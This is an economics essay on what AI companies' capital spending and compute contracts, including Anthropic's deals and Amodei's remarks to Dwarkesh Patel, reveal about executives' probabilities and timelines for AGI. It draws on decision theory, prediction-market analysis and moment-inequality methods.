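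The other three big spenders, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald. The four companies' combined free cash flow for the previous 12 months was 59% lower than a quarter earlier. Alphabet blamed part of its shortfall on a European fine and on building up an inventory of chips to sell. A company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings, but it may still be able to do so. Alphabet, for example, sold notes and stock that quarter.

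Raising money may have become more expensive since then. Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn, and *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. A low share price matters most to executives who are confident of AGI. If they think their company's shares are worth twice the market price, then selling $10 billion of stock means giving up shares they value at $20 billion. For them *c* is 2, and in the example above the upper bound disappears. They could borrow instead, but if lenders refuse because they doubt the company can repay, the company's restraint reflects the lenders' beliefs rather than the executives'.

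Jassy said on the October earnings call that it would be more convenient to spread Amazon's spending over 25 years, but told investors, "We can fund this plan." He had an incentive to sound confident, and he didn't say whether Amazon could fund a plan twice as large. That matters because an upper bound on Amazon's *p* has to come from spending that Amazon could have afforded but turned down.

### Why Anthropic didn't buy $1 trillion of computing a year

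Executives seldom explain in public why they didn't spend more, but Amodei did in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use a computer as people do. This is close to AGI, though defined differently. He was 90% confident that it would exist within ten years and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take only one to three. Patel asked why someone who believed this wasn't buying as much computing power as possible. At the time, Anthropic had announced plans to spend $50 billion on US data centers, while Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*.

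Amodei replied that computing has to be ordered one or two years before it is needed. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year in January. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of the year and $1 trillion a year later, enough to pay for $1 trillion of computing a year. But if Anthropic signed contracts on that scale and its revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion.

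Let *t* be Amodei's probability that the revenue arrives on time. If Anthropic signs the contracts, it gains *G* when the revenue is on time and loses *L* when it is late. Declining makes sense if *tG* is at most (1 − *t*)*L*, which means

*t* ≤ *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The upper bound on *t* is 50% if the loss equals the gain, 80% if the loss is four times the gain, and 90% if it is nine times the gain. Bankruptcy would cost Anthropic's owners the whole company, including everything it might earn later, so *L* could be several times *G*. Amodei could therefore have declined even if he was fairly sure that the revenue would come on time.

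Revenue would also arrive at a different time from AGI, and Amodei was much less sure about when it would come than about when AGI would. He thought trillions of dollars a year in revenue might come one or two years after the "country of geniuses", or conceivably five, because companies take time to adopt new tools, and new medicines need trials and factories.

Suppose that only AGI could bring in $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Let *p* here be the probability that AGI arrives early enough to do so, and let *d* be the probability that customers then adopt it fast enough. The probability of that revenue, *t*, is then *p* × *d*. If *t* is at most 50% and *d* is 90%, *p* is at most 56%. If *d* is only 50%, *p* could be as high as 100%. Someone who puts both *p* and *d* at 50% has a *t* of 25% and should decline the contracts whenever the possible loss is more than a third of the possible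 gain. So Amodei's caution is consistent with his forecast.

Patel wasn't persuaded. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run an actual country of geniuses, and that the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI if existing companies were slow to hire them. In terms of the formula, he was arguing that *d* is close to 1 and *G* is enormous.

Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would gain much more than spending $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain" but repeated that a company whose timing was off by a year could destroy itself. Competition does affect what declining implies about *t*. If a rival's purchases raised *G* from a quarter of *L* to the same size as *L*, the upper bound on *t* implied by declining would fall from 80% to 50%. Their disagreement depends on *L*/*G*,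 which neither of them estimated.

Asked about signing contracts for $10 trillion of computing, Amodei also said that so much "can't be produced". By his own estimates, $1 trillion a year of computing probably couldn't be produced either. He estimated that the whole industry would build 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and 30–40 gigawatts in 2027. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion a year pays for 67 to 100 gigawatts, more than the industry would build in both years combined. Anthropic could hardly have bought that much by the end of 2027 whatever Amodei believed, so its decision not to try gives no upper bound on *p*.

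Patel then pointed out that even the slowest version of Amodei's forecast seemed to justify $10 trillion of computing by 2029. Amodei answered that the industry was on course to spend on roughly that scale. If construction kept tripling, it would reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029, or $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Patel concluded that someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars could hold the same position as Amodei. Amodei said that this wasn't his view, and that he found it hard to imagine trillions in revenue not arriving before 2030. Both could be right, because someone with the ten-year view could have made the same purchases as Anthropic, even though Amodei said he expected the revenue sooner.

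### What Anthropic has bought since

Anthropic soon began buying far more computing. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for its coding and office tools took the company by surprise and that it scrambled to find capacity. Estimates of its total commitments vary, probably because they count different leases and options. One is up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Another is at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion including leased chips (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Almost none of this appears in Anthropic's capex. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, when it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026,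 *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Even the highest estimates cover many years of payments, so they are far below $1 trillion a year. They fit Amodei's statement to Patel that Anthropic would end up supporting hundreds of billions of dollars, not trillions.

Revenue has grown fast enough to justify buying more, but perhaps not $1 trillion a year. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have brought annualized revenue to about $42 billion by the middle of the third quarter, and the actual figure for that quarter was $67 billion. Growth then slowed to 45% over the quarter, as Mowshowitz notes, or about 4.4-fold a year. At that pace, annualized revenue would be roughly $520 billion at the end of 2027, about half of what would be needed to support spending $1 trillion a year.

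Amodei's forecast for AGI needn't have changed between Anthropic's restraint in February and its later purchases of computing. Customers were buying more of Anthropic's existing products, and the company needed computing to serve them. An outsider might have read the restraint as doubt about AGI and the purchases as a change of mind.

The contracts still expose Anthropic to the danger Amodei described, because it can't cancel most of them but many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. In June its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

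Some contracts are easier to leave. Willison (2026) quotes a May SpaceX filing describing an agreement for Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in total. Either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave at a cost of about $3.75 billion. A firm with that option doesn't need to believe anything about 2029 when it signs, so the $45 billion is very weak evidence about *p*. Anthropic's July deal for "up to" 2 gigawatts of AMD chips (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026) may also commit it to less than the full 2 gigawatts.

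### Spending to keep up with rivals

A firm may invest because it would lose more by staying out. Suppose that if AGI arrives, rivals take the firm's customers, and it loses *D* dollars for each dollar it didn't invest. In the earlier formulas, R_A included any such loss. Here R_A covers only what an invested dollar earns, to show the effect of *D* separately.

If the firm invests the dollar, it expects to get back *p* × R_A + (1 − *p*) × R_N. If it doesn't, it keeps the dollar but expects to lose *p* × *D*. Investing makes sense if

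*p* ≥ (1 − R_N) / (R_A + *D* − R_N).

In the example with ranges of returns, the last dollar returned at most $10 with AGI and 80 cents without it, so the safe lower bound was 0.2/9.2, or 2.2%. If *D* is 10, the bound falls to 0.2/19.2, or 1.0%.

A firm could also lose customers to its rivals in a world without AGI. If it loses *C* dollars in either case, the lower bound becomes

*p* ≥ (1 − *C* − R_N) / (R_A − R_N).

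A much smaller loss now makes a much bigger difference:

| Loss from not investing a dollar | Lower bound if the loss comes only with AGI | Lower bound if it comes either way |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| $0.10 | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| $0.20 | 2.1% | 0 |
| $1 | 2.0% | 0 |
| $10 | 1.0% | 0 |

Without AGI, the investment loses 20 cents per dollar. If it also prevents a 20-cent loss in that case, the firm breaks even and will invest at any *p*. If the investment instead prevents a $10 loss that would occur only with AGI, the firm still loses 20 cents without AGI, so it needs some belief in AGI to invest.

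Fear of missing AGI therefore weakens the lower bound, while ordinary competition can remove it. The cloud business shows signs of such competition. Jassy told investors that customers who spend more on AI at AWS also buy more of its older services, such as storage and networking. If so, a cloud company with no AI capacity to sell may lose some of its other business too. Nobody has published an estimate of that loss per dollar of capex, but if a dollar returns 80 cents without AGI, preventing a 20-cent loss would be enough to remove the bound.

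Developers of AI models face the same pressure. Amodei told Patel that a company that stopped training new models would lose its customers. That would happen whether or not anyone built AGI. Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI, but this loss is closer to *D* because it depends on AI becoming much more capable.

When a firm refuses to build, the threat from rivals has the opposite effect and tightens the upper bound on its probability of AGI. If turning down the second data center would lose the bold firm $10 billion should AGI arrive, its upper bound falls from 37.5% to 0.6/2.6, or 23%, because it refused despite a stronger reason to build. A safe upper bound has to use the smallest plausible loss, though, which may be zero.

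### What firms believe about their rivals

The size of these losses depends on what rivals do, so a firm's spending reflects its beliefs about them as well as about AGI. Suppose that the owner of the first $10 billion data center would lose $25 billion by not building it, but only if AGI arrives and a rival has built one. To justify building, the owner needs a *p* of 20% if sure that the rival won't build, but only 10% if sure that it will. An outsider who sees the data center being built can't tell which of these beliefs the owner held.

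Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, works out when a researcher can separate what firms believe about their rivals from what they stand to earn. His simplest case has two firms that each choose between a high and a low price. The same reasoning applies if they choose whether to build. Let *b* be one firm's probability that its rival will build, and let π₁ and π₀ be what the firm gains by building if the rival does and doesn't build. The firm's expected gain is

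*Q* = π₀ + *b* × (π₁ − π₀).

A researcher who watches the firm choose in many similar markets, and knows how the firm's private costs vary, can infer *Q* from the share of markets in which the firm builds. That gives one equation with three unknowns, *b*, π₁ and π₀, so the researcher can't infer the belief from choices alone.

Good data on both revenue and costs solve the problem, because they give π₁ and π₀. For example, if the firm gains $6 billion when the rival stays out and loses $4 billion when it builds, and *Q* is $1 billion, then *b* is 50%. This works only if the rival's choice affects the firm's profit, since otherwise the firm would behave the same way whatever it believed. Data on revenue alone aren't enough, because for any value of *b*, some set of costs would explain the firm's choices.

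Aguirregabiria also shows what a researcher can learn without cost data. The trick is to find something that changes the rival's costs but has no direct effect on the firm's own profits, such as the wages the rival pays. If the firm behaves differently when the rival's wages change, it must be because it expects the rival to behave differently. Comparing the firm's behavior at three levels of the rival's wages gives the ratio of two changes in belief:

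(*b*₁ − *b*₂) / (*b*₁ − *b*₃) = (*Q*₁ − *Q*₂) / (*Q*₁ − *Q*₃).

The unknown payoffs cancel out, and the researcher can compare the ratio with how often the rival built at each wage. If the two don't match, the firm has misjudged its rival. The ratio doesn't give the level of any belief.

Such mistakes seem to be common in new markets. Aguirregabiria cites evidence of biased beliefs among American telephone companies after deregulation and among British fast-food chains in their early years. AI companies may be making similar mistakes. A company that overestimates its rivals' plans will spend more to defend itself, even if its *p* is low.

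It would be hard to apply these methods to AI capex. The theory assumes data from a very large number of markets, whereas the few companies building data centers compete in largely one market. Aguirregabiria's method also requires that a firm's profits depend on its rival's choices and not directly on the rival's costs. Electricity prices might stand in for wages, but a rival's power costs also affect the price at which it sells computing. The method would also reveal beliefs about rivals, not about AGI. To learn about *p* in the same way, a researcher would need something that changes executives' estimates of when AGI will arrive but doesn't change what a data center would earn with or without AGI. The release of a more capable model wouldn't qualify, because it also brings in customers.

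## Turning probability bounds into bounds on arrival dates

People who argue about AGI usually argue about dates, but *p* is the probability that AGI arrives within an asset's working life. A chip scrapped in 2031 earns nothing extra if AGI arrives in 2035, so an executive who is sure AGI will come in 2035 should make the same decision about that chip as one who is sure it will never come. An analyst therefore has to know how long the assets last before saying anything about arrival dates.

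### How long the assets last

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment depreciates by 25% a year, which implies a working life of about four years. Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years and its data centers over seven to 40 years.

Alphabet's figures are accounting lives, the periods over which a company spreads an asset's cost in its accounts. The relevant period for *p* is the economic life, which ends when a chip earns less than its electricity and upkeep cost, even if it still works. Companies have a reason to choose long accounting lives, because lower yearly depreciation raises reported profit. Microsoft extended the life of its servers from four years to six in its 2023 fiscal year, which it estimated would add about $3.7 billion to that year's operating income. Amazon also moved to six years, but in 2025 it returned to five for some servers, citing the pace of AI development.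 Wachter and Wachter mention estimates of only two to three years for AI chips in heavy use.

AGI might also lengthen a chip's economic life. If AGI made computing scarce, owners would keep running old chips they would otherwise scrap.

An analyst who isn't sure how long the equipment will last can still state safe bounds. If it will last between three and seven years, the lower bound on *p* can safely be applied to the next seven years and the upper bound to the next three.

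Construction time extends the period further. According to Fitzgerald, Meta will start leasing its Texas data center in 2028 and its Louisiana one in 2029. Chips installed in Louisiana in 2029 that last five years will work until 2034, so the relevant event is AGI within about seven years of late 2026. That includes AGI that arrives before the building opens, although Meta earns nothing from the building until then. But Meta may not have to order those chips until 2028, and that order would be evidence of its executives' beliefs in 2028.

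### From one date to the others

Let *F*(*t*) be the decision-maker's probability that AGI arrives within *t* years. *F* can't fall as *t* rises, because if AGI has arrived by 2031, it has also arrived by 2040.

In the example with invented ranges of returns, the safe bounds on *p* were 2.2% and 61.5%. Suppose that the equipment lasts five years and, for now, that AGI is worth the same to its owner whenever it arrives in that time. Then *F*(5) is between 2.2% and 61.5%, which implies the following bounds at other dates:

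| Period | Lowest possible *F* | Highest possible *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Less than five years | 0 | 61.5% |
| Five years | 2.2% | 61.5% |
| More than five years | 2.2% | 100% |

Very different beliefs fit these bounds. One executive might think AGI has a 2.2% chance of arriving within five years and will otherwise never arrive. Another might think it has a 60% chance of arriving next month and is certain to arrive by year six.

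The median arrival date is the date by which the decision-maker thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It is within five years if *F*(5) is at least 50%, and later otherwise. The range from 2.2% to 61.5% includes values on both sides of 50%, so it doesn't restrict the median. But *F*(5) is at most 61.5%, so the date by which the decision-maker is, for example, 75% sure that AGI will have arrived must be more than five years away.

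A narrower range for *p* can restrict the median arrival date. The bold firm that built one $10 billion data center and turned down another had a *p* between 20% and 37.5%. If both data centers would last five years, the firm's median is more than five years away, but the range sets no upper limit on it.

### Assuming a constant yearly chance

To get a median from a single probability, an analyst has to assume something about how the chance of AGI changes over time. The simplest assumption is that if AGI hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving in the next year is always the same number, *h*. Then

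*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*,

and the median wait, given *F*(5) = *p*, is

5 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − *p*) years.

| *p* over five years | Yearly chance (*h*) | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 0.44% | 158 years |
| 20% | 4.4% | 16 years |
| 37.5% | 9.0% | 7.4 years |
| 61.5% | 17.4% | 3.6 years |

The example's range for *p* therefore becomes a median wait of between 3.6 and 158 years. The spending is evidence only about the first five years, and anything beyond that comes from the assumption that the yearly chance stays constant. Suppose an executive puts the yearly chance at 0.44% for five years and at 20% after that, perhaps because they think one difficult research problem will take about five years to solve. The median wait is then eight years instead of 158. Both forecasts justify the same purchases, because they differ only after the owner has scrapped the equipment.

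A constant annual chance is also a strange assumption for a technology changing so fast. In their model of booms in AI productivity, Wachter and Wachter instead assume a 50% chance of a boom in each of 2029 and 2030 and about 4% a year after that. Someone who buys equipment at the start of 2029 would then have a 78% chance of seeing at least one boom within five years and an 82% chance within ten. A constant annual chance that gave the same 78% within five years would give 95% within ten.

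### When AGI arrives late in an asset's life

AGI is worth less to a chip's owner if it arrives when the chip is nearly worn out, and this affects the two bounds differently. In the earlier example, a dollar spent on equipment that lasts five years returns 57 cents without AGI, $3.79 if AGI arrives on the first day, and $1.10 if it arrives after four years.

If a risk-neutral firm buys this equipment, its *F*(5) must be at least 13%. The purchase sets no minimum on the chance of AGI within three years, because an executive certain that AGI would arrive after exactly four years would also buy it.

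If the firm was free to buy the equipment but turned it down, the upper bound depends on the period:

| Period | Highest possible *F* |
|---|---|
| Two years | 25% |
| Three years | 39% |
| Four years | 82% |
| Five years | 100% |

There is no upper bound at five years because an AGI that arrives just before the equipment wears out adds almost nothing to the equipment's earnings. Even an executive who was sure that AGI would arrive within five years might turn the equipment down.

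The 61.5% bound needs the same correction. It assumes that the next dollar would return at least $1.50 with AGI, so it applies only to arrival dates early enough to produce that return. For the equipment in this example, AGI would have to arrive within a little over three years.

### Assets with different lives

Companies buy chips, buildings and electricity together, but these last for different lengths of time. Alphabet has signed a $9.9 billion power contract that runs from 2027 to 2047, and some of its data center leases last 25 years. In principle, commitments of different lengths could provide bounds at several dates.

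Suppose a firm's investment in chips shows that *F*(5) is between 2.2% and 61.5%. The firm also puts up a building that lasts 20 years and would lose money without AGI, which shows that *F*(20) is at least 30%. The lower bound on the firm's probability of AGI is then 2.2% from year five and 30% from year 20. If the firm's decision to turn down another building shows that *F*(20) is at most 45%, *F*(5) can't be above 45% either. The median is then more than 20 years away, which the chips alone could not have shown.

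But long-lived assets are usually the easiest to use for something else. A company can fill a building with ordinary servers or rent it out, and it may be able to use or resell the electricity. If those uses would repay the cost, the building gives no lower bound. AI chips have fewer other uses, so buying them is stronger evidence of a company's beliefs about AI, but only for the next few years. And most of the money goes into equipment. Wachter and Wachter cite economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $28 billion for chips and other hardware, and $13 billion for the building and its power supply.

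A building also outlasts several generations of chips. Its owner can wait to see how AI develops before buying the next generation, so someone building today doesn't need a firm view about the 2040s. Discounting makes distant dates matter even less. At a required return of 10%, a dollar that arrives in 19 years is worth 16 cents now.

If a company approves the chips and the building as one project, the decision gives only one lower bound. To be safe, an analyst should apply it to the probability that AGI arrives by the end of the building's life, since AGI might repay the project at any time until then.

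### Do any published forecasts conflict with the spending?

For a purchase in December 2026, *F*(5) is the probability of AGI by December 2031. If the bounds exclude a forecast, the executives who made the decision don't hold it, but the forecast could still be right.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Such a system might not be AGI, since it could be bad at practicing law. But the group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher standard than AGI, so anyone who accepts a figure in this range must assign at least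 that probability to AGI by 2031.

In the example, a forecast of 65% before 2028 exceeds the upper bound of 61.5%, even if that bound holds for only three years. A forecast of 35% could fit, but only if the forecaster doesn't expect AGI to become much more likely soon after 2027. The conflict is less clear if the 65% forecast assumes no slowdown. An executive who sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay AGI beyond 2031 could then put the probability of AGI before 2028 as low as 45.5%.

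Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses an easier standard. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he put the chance at 50% for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

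AGI as defined here falls between Legg's two standards, so whether his forecast fits the bounds depends on which capabilities earn the owner the returns in the example. If minimal AGI is enough, Legg's 50% is within the bounds, and an executive who shares that forecast would break them only by putting the chance of minimal AGI by the end of 2031 above 61.5%. If the returns require full AGI, and full AGI comes six years after minimal AGI, then minimal AGI at the end of 2027 would mean full AGI at the end of 2033, after the equipment has worn out. An executive with that forecast might put *F*(5) close to zero, which is below the lower bound.

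More cautious forecasts can also fit the example's range. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Wachter and Wachter cite, the combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance that they would by 2047. The probability by 2031 must therefore lie between 10% and 50%, which is within the range. But someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2043 below 1% must also put the probability by 2031 below 1%, so the lower bound of 2.2% excludes that view.

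These conflicts all depend on invented returns, and the real spending doesn't clearly exclude any of the forecasts. Amazon's and Alphabet's data centers may pay for themselves without AGI, so their spending fits even a forecast that AGI will never arrive. At the other extreme, an executive who expects AGI in 2027 might not spend more than these companies do, because chips are scarce and revenue may come a year or more after the technology. Meta's spending comes closest to excluding a forecast. If its last dollar would lose money without AGI, and its executives want only to make a profit, they can't be certain that AGI won't arrive within their chips' lifetime.

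## Combining the decisions of several firms and years

A single firm's capex may leave a wide range for *p*. But several large firms have been investing heavily in AI for years, so an analyst has many decisions to combine. How much the extra decisions narrow the range depends on whether the decision-makers hold the same belief.

### Shared and separate beliefs

Suppose an analyst has worked out safe bounds for three firms. A cloud company's *p* is between 2% and 62%, a software company's is between 10% and 80%, and a social network's is between 5% and 40%. All three bought equipment with the same working life in the same month, so each *p* refers to the same event.

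If the three firms share one belief, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 10% and 40%. The software company's decision sets the minimum, the social network's sets the maximum, and the cloud company's does not narrow the range further.

If the firms may disagree, the analyst learns nothing about one firm from the others, but can still bound the average of their beliefs. That average lies between 5.7%, the average of the three minimums, and 60.7%, the average of the three maximums. This range is 55 percentage points wide, the same as the average width of the three original ranges, so adding more firms with similar ranges wouldn't narrow it.

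There are weaker assumptions than a shared belief. The analyst might assume only that no two firms differ by more than a certain amount:

| Largest difference between any two firms | Range for the average belief |
|---|---|
| None (shared belief) | 10% to 40% |
| 5 points | 6.7% to 43.3% |
| 10 points | 5.7% to 46.7% |
| 20 points | 5.7% to 53.3% |
| No limit | 5.7% to 60.7% |

Executives at rival firms read much of the same research, which makes very different beliefs less likely. But they also see their own firms' unreleased models, and people who expect AGI soon may prefer to work at firms whose leaders agree with them. The assumption that all the firms hold exactly the same belief is therefore a strong one.

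Sometimes the ranges don't overlap. Suppose a fourth firm, which rents out AI chips, has a *p* between 45% and 90%. No single belief can be both at least 45% and at most 40%, so at least one assumption is false. The lack of overlap doesn't show whether the chip firm and the social network disagree or the analyst misjudged the returns, constraints or risk attitudes of one of them.

An overlap also doesn't confirm that the firms agree. The cloud company could put *p* at 3%, the software company at 70% and the social network at 6%. Each belief fits that firm's original range, but none is between 10% and 40%.

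An overlap also becomes more sensitive to errors as firms are added, because its ends are the highest minimum and the lowest maximum. If the analyst has overestimated one firm's minimum, that estimate may become the lower bound for all of them. A very narrow overlap among many firms may therefore mean that the assumptions nearly contradict each other, rather than that the analyst has measured the belief precisely.

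One firm's decisions from different years are harder to combine, because executives change their minds and equipment bought in 2024 and 2026 wears out at different times. The analyst can look for an overlap between the bounds only after converting them to the same arrival date and assuming that the executives' forecast stayed the same.

### What a market price shows about average beliefs

The closest precedent for inferring average beliefs from total spending comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if a future event happens and nothing otherwise. Commentators often read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what the price implies about traders' beliefs when they disagree with each other.

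He assumes a large number of risk-neutral traders, each with a fixed budget unrelated to their beliefs. A "yes" contract costs *B* dollars and a "no" contract costs 1 − *B*. Anyone who thinks the event's probability is above *B* spends their whole budget on "yes", and anyone who thinks it is below *B* spends it all on "no".

The market issues one "yes" and one "no" contract for each dollar in the traders' budgets. If a fraction *s* of the money goes to "yes" at price *B*, it buys *s*/*B* "yes" contracts per dollar of total budget. Since the market issues one "yes" contract per dollar, *s* must equal *B*. At a price of 0.30, 30% of the traders think the probability is above 30%, and the other 70% think it is below.

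The price doesn't show how far above or below. The average belief is highest if the 30% are certain that the event will happen and everyone else puts it just under 30%:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

It is lowest if the 30% are just above the price and everyone else thinks the event is impossible:

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.09.

A price of 0.30 is therefore consistent with any average belief between 9% and 51%. For a price of *B*, the average lies between *B*² and 2*B* − *B*². This range is widest at a price of 0.50, where it runs from 25% to 75%, and narrows as the price approaches 0 or 1. A price of 0.05 puts the average between about 0.3% and 9.8%.

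Manski also considered traders who learn from the price. If they move their beliefs toward it without crossing it, they stay on the same side of the market and the price doesn't change. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the result still holds for the average belief weighted by wealth, but not for the unweighted average across traders.

These wide bounds depend on how traders bet. Someone who puts the probability at 31% bets as much as someone who is certain, so the price reflects which side people are on but not how strongly they feel. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model in which traders bet more when they disagree more with the price. If a trader's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth, which is the γ = 1 case described earlier, a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* buys

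*y*(*q* − *B*) / (*B*(1 − *B*))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.30, a trader with $100 who puts the probability at 40% spends about $14, and one who is certain spends all $100. Purchases and sales must balance, so if wealth is unrelated to beliefs, the average of *q* − *B* must be zero. The price then equals the average belief exactly.

Under other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average belief, but usually only slightly. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose beliefs were spread over 10 percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average. They also examined an online football contest in which about 1,320 people per game estimated each team's chance of winning. Prediction market prices for the same games were close to the average estimate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's example a worst case. In *Risk Aversion,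 Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, the economist Steven Gjerstad also finds that the price is very near the average belief for plausible beliefs and levels of risk aversion.

The reassurance is weaker when people disagree widely. When a survey asked Americans for the chance that a stock fund would rise by at least 10% in a year, the average answer was 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that when beliefs varied this much, the price their model predicted depended significantly on the traders' attitudes to risk. Beliefs about AGI may vary at least as much.

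Part of Manski's reasoning also applies to capex. Suppose ten equally large, risk-neutral firms can each build the $10 billion data center that breaks even at a *p* of 20%, and three of them do. The three builders put *p* at 20% or more, and the other seven put it at 20% or less. The average belief is then at least 0.3 × 20%, or 6%, and at most 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 20%, or 44%. More generally, if a fraction *s* of firms build and the break-even probability is *T*, the average belief is between *sT* and *s* + (1 − *s*)*T*. Setting both *s* and *T* equal to the price gives Manski's bounds.

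In a prediction market, a public price adjusts until *s* and *T* are equal. No such price exists for data centers, so an outsider has to estimate *T* from the returns. A prediction market contract also pays every holder the same known amount, whereas each firm would earn a different, unknown amount from AGI. Skeptics in a prediction market can buy "no", but a skeptical firm can't build fewer than zero data centers, so total capex doesn't distinguish a mildly skeptical firm from one that thinks AGI is impossible.

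The logarithmic case applies even less well to AI investment. It assumes that traders have nothing else at stake in the event, while AGI could transform the rest of a technology company's business. So total capex can't be read as an average belief the way a prediction market price sometimes can.

### Averaging over many decisions

Another way to combine decisions is to average over so many of them that individual surprises cancel out. A moment inequality is a condition that must hold on average across many decisions but may fail for any one of them. The study of cash machines described earlier used such conditions to estimate costs. *What do Exporters Know?* (Dickstein and Morales, 2018) used them where firms' expected earnings were unknown.

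One study examined Chilean manufacturers' decisions about where to export from 1995 to 2005. It covered 266 chemical companies that could sell to 22 countries and 372 food companies that could sell to 34. The researchers wanted to know how large the fixed cost of entering a country's market was, such as the cost of finding customers.

As a simplified example, suppose every firm faces the same fixed cost of exporting, and a firm exports if it expects to make at least that much profit from export sales before paying the cost. An outsider can't see the expected profit but can estimate the actual profit, which equals the expected profit plus a forecast error. Over thousands of decisions, these errors roughly cancel. If exporters made $100,000 on average before the fixed cost, they had expected about $100,000 on average, so the cost is at most about $100,000. If the firms that didn't export would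 have made $80,000 on average, the cost is at least about $80,000.

Fixed costs vary between firms, and firms that export tend to have lower fixed costs. Dickstein and Morales correct for this by assuming that the unobserved differences follow a bell curve. They also add a second set of inequalities, based on the odds that a firm exports. Using both sets narrowed the results. For chemical companies, the extra cost of exporting 10,000 kilometers farther was between $142,500 and $194,200, compared with $101,300 to $293,400 using the second set alone.

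Surprises cancel only if the researchers group decisions by something the firms knew at the time. Among countries where demand unexpectedly boomed, for example, nearly all the surprises would be good ones. Dickstein and Morales therefore assume that each firm knew *at least* the distance to the country, Chile's exports to it in the previous year, and the firm's own domestic sales that year.

They compared the results with those under two stronger assumptions. The table gives the average fixed cost for chemical companies in thousands of US dollars at 2000 prices. The bottom row shows 95% confidence ranges.

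| What the firm is assumed to know | Argentina | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its future export revenue (perfect foresight) | 868 | 2,621 | 1,645 |
| Only the three facts | 349 | 1,069 | 668 |
| At least the three facts | 80–103 | 309–414 | 181–240 |

Under the weakest assumption, the estimated costs are only about 9% to 16% of the perfect-foresight estimates. Assuming perfect foresight overstates the cost because a firm that missed a profitable market seems to have been kept out by a high cost, when it may just not have foreseen the sales. Someone who assumed that Anthropic had foreseen the 2026 demand for its products would similarly mistake its restraint in February for extreme caution.

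Dickstein and Morales also tested what firms knew by checking whether any fixed costs would satisfy all the inequalities. They rejected perfect foresight in both industries but found no evidence against the assumption that firms knew the three facts. Large firms also seemed to know how favorable each foreign market had been in the previous year, whereas small firms mostly did not.

### AGI is one event for every firm

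The Chilean method works because one exporter's bad surprise in Japan can offset another's good surprise in Argentina, but surprises about AGI don't offset each other this way.

If 1,000 firms each correctly put the chance of a separate event at 30%, about 300 of the events will happen, and the total will rarely be below 270 or above 330. If all 1,000 firms instead correctly put the chance of AGI at 30%, AGI will arrive for all of them or for none, because they are all judging the same event.

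If 1,000 firms each spend a dollar that returns $3 with AGI and 50 cents without it, and each puts the chance of AGI at 30%, each expects to get back $1.25. Without AGI, they all get 50 cents, and an analyst who assumed that their errors had canceled out would conclude that they had expected to lose half their money and invested anyway. With AGI, the analyst would conclude that they had expected to triple it. Studying a million firms would not correct either conclusion, because they would all still get the same return.

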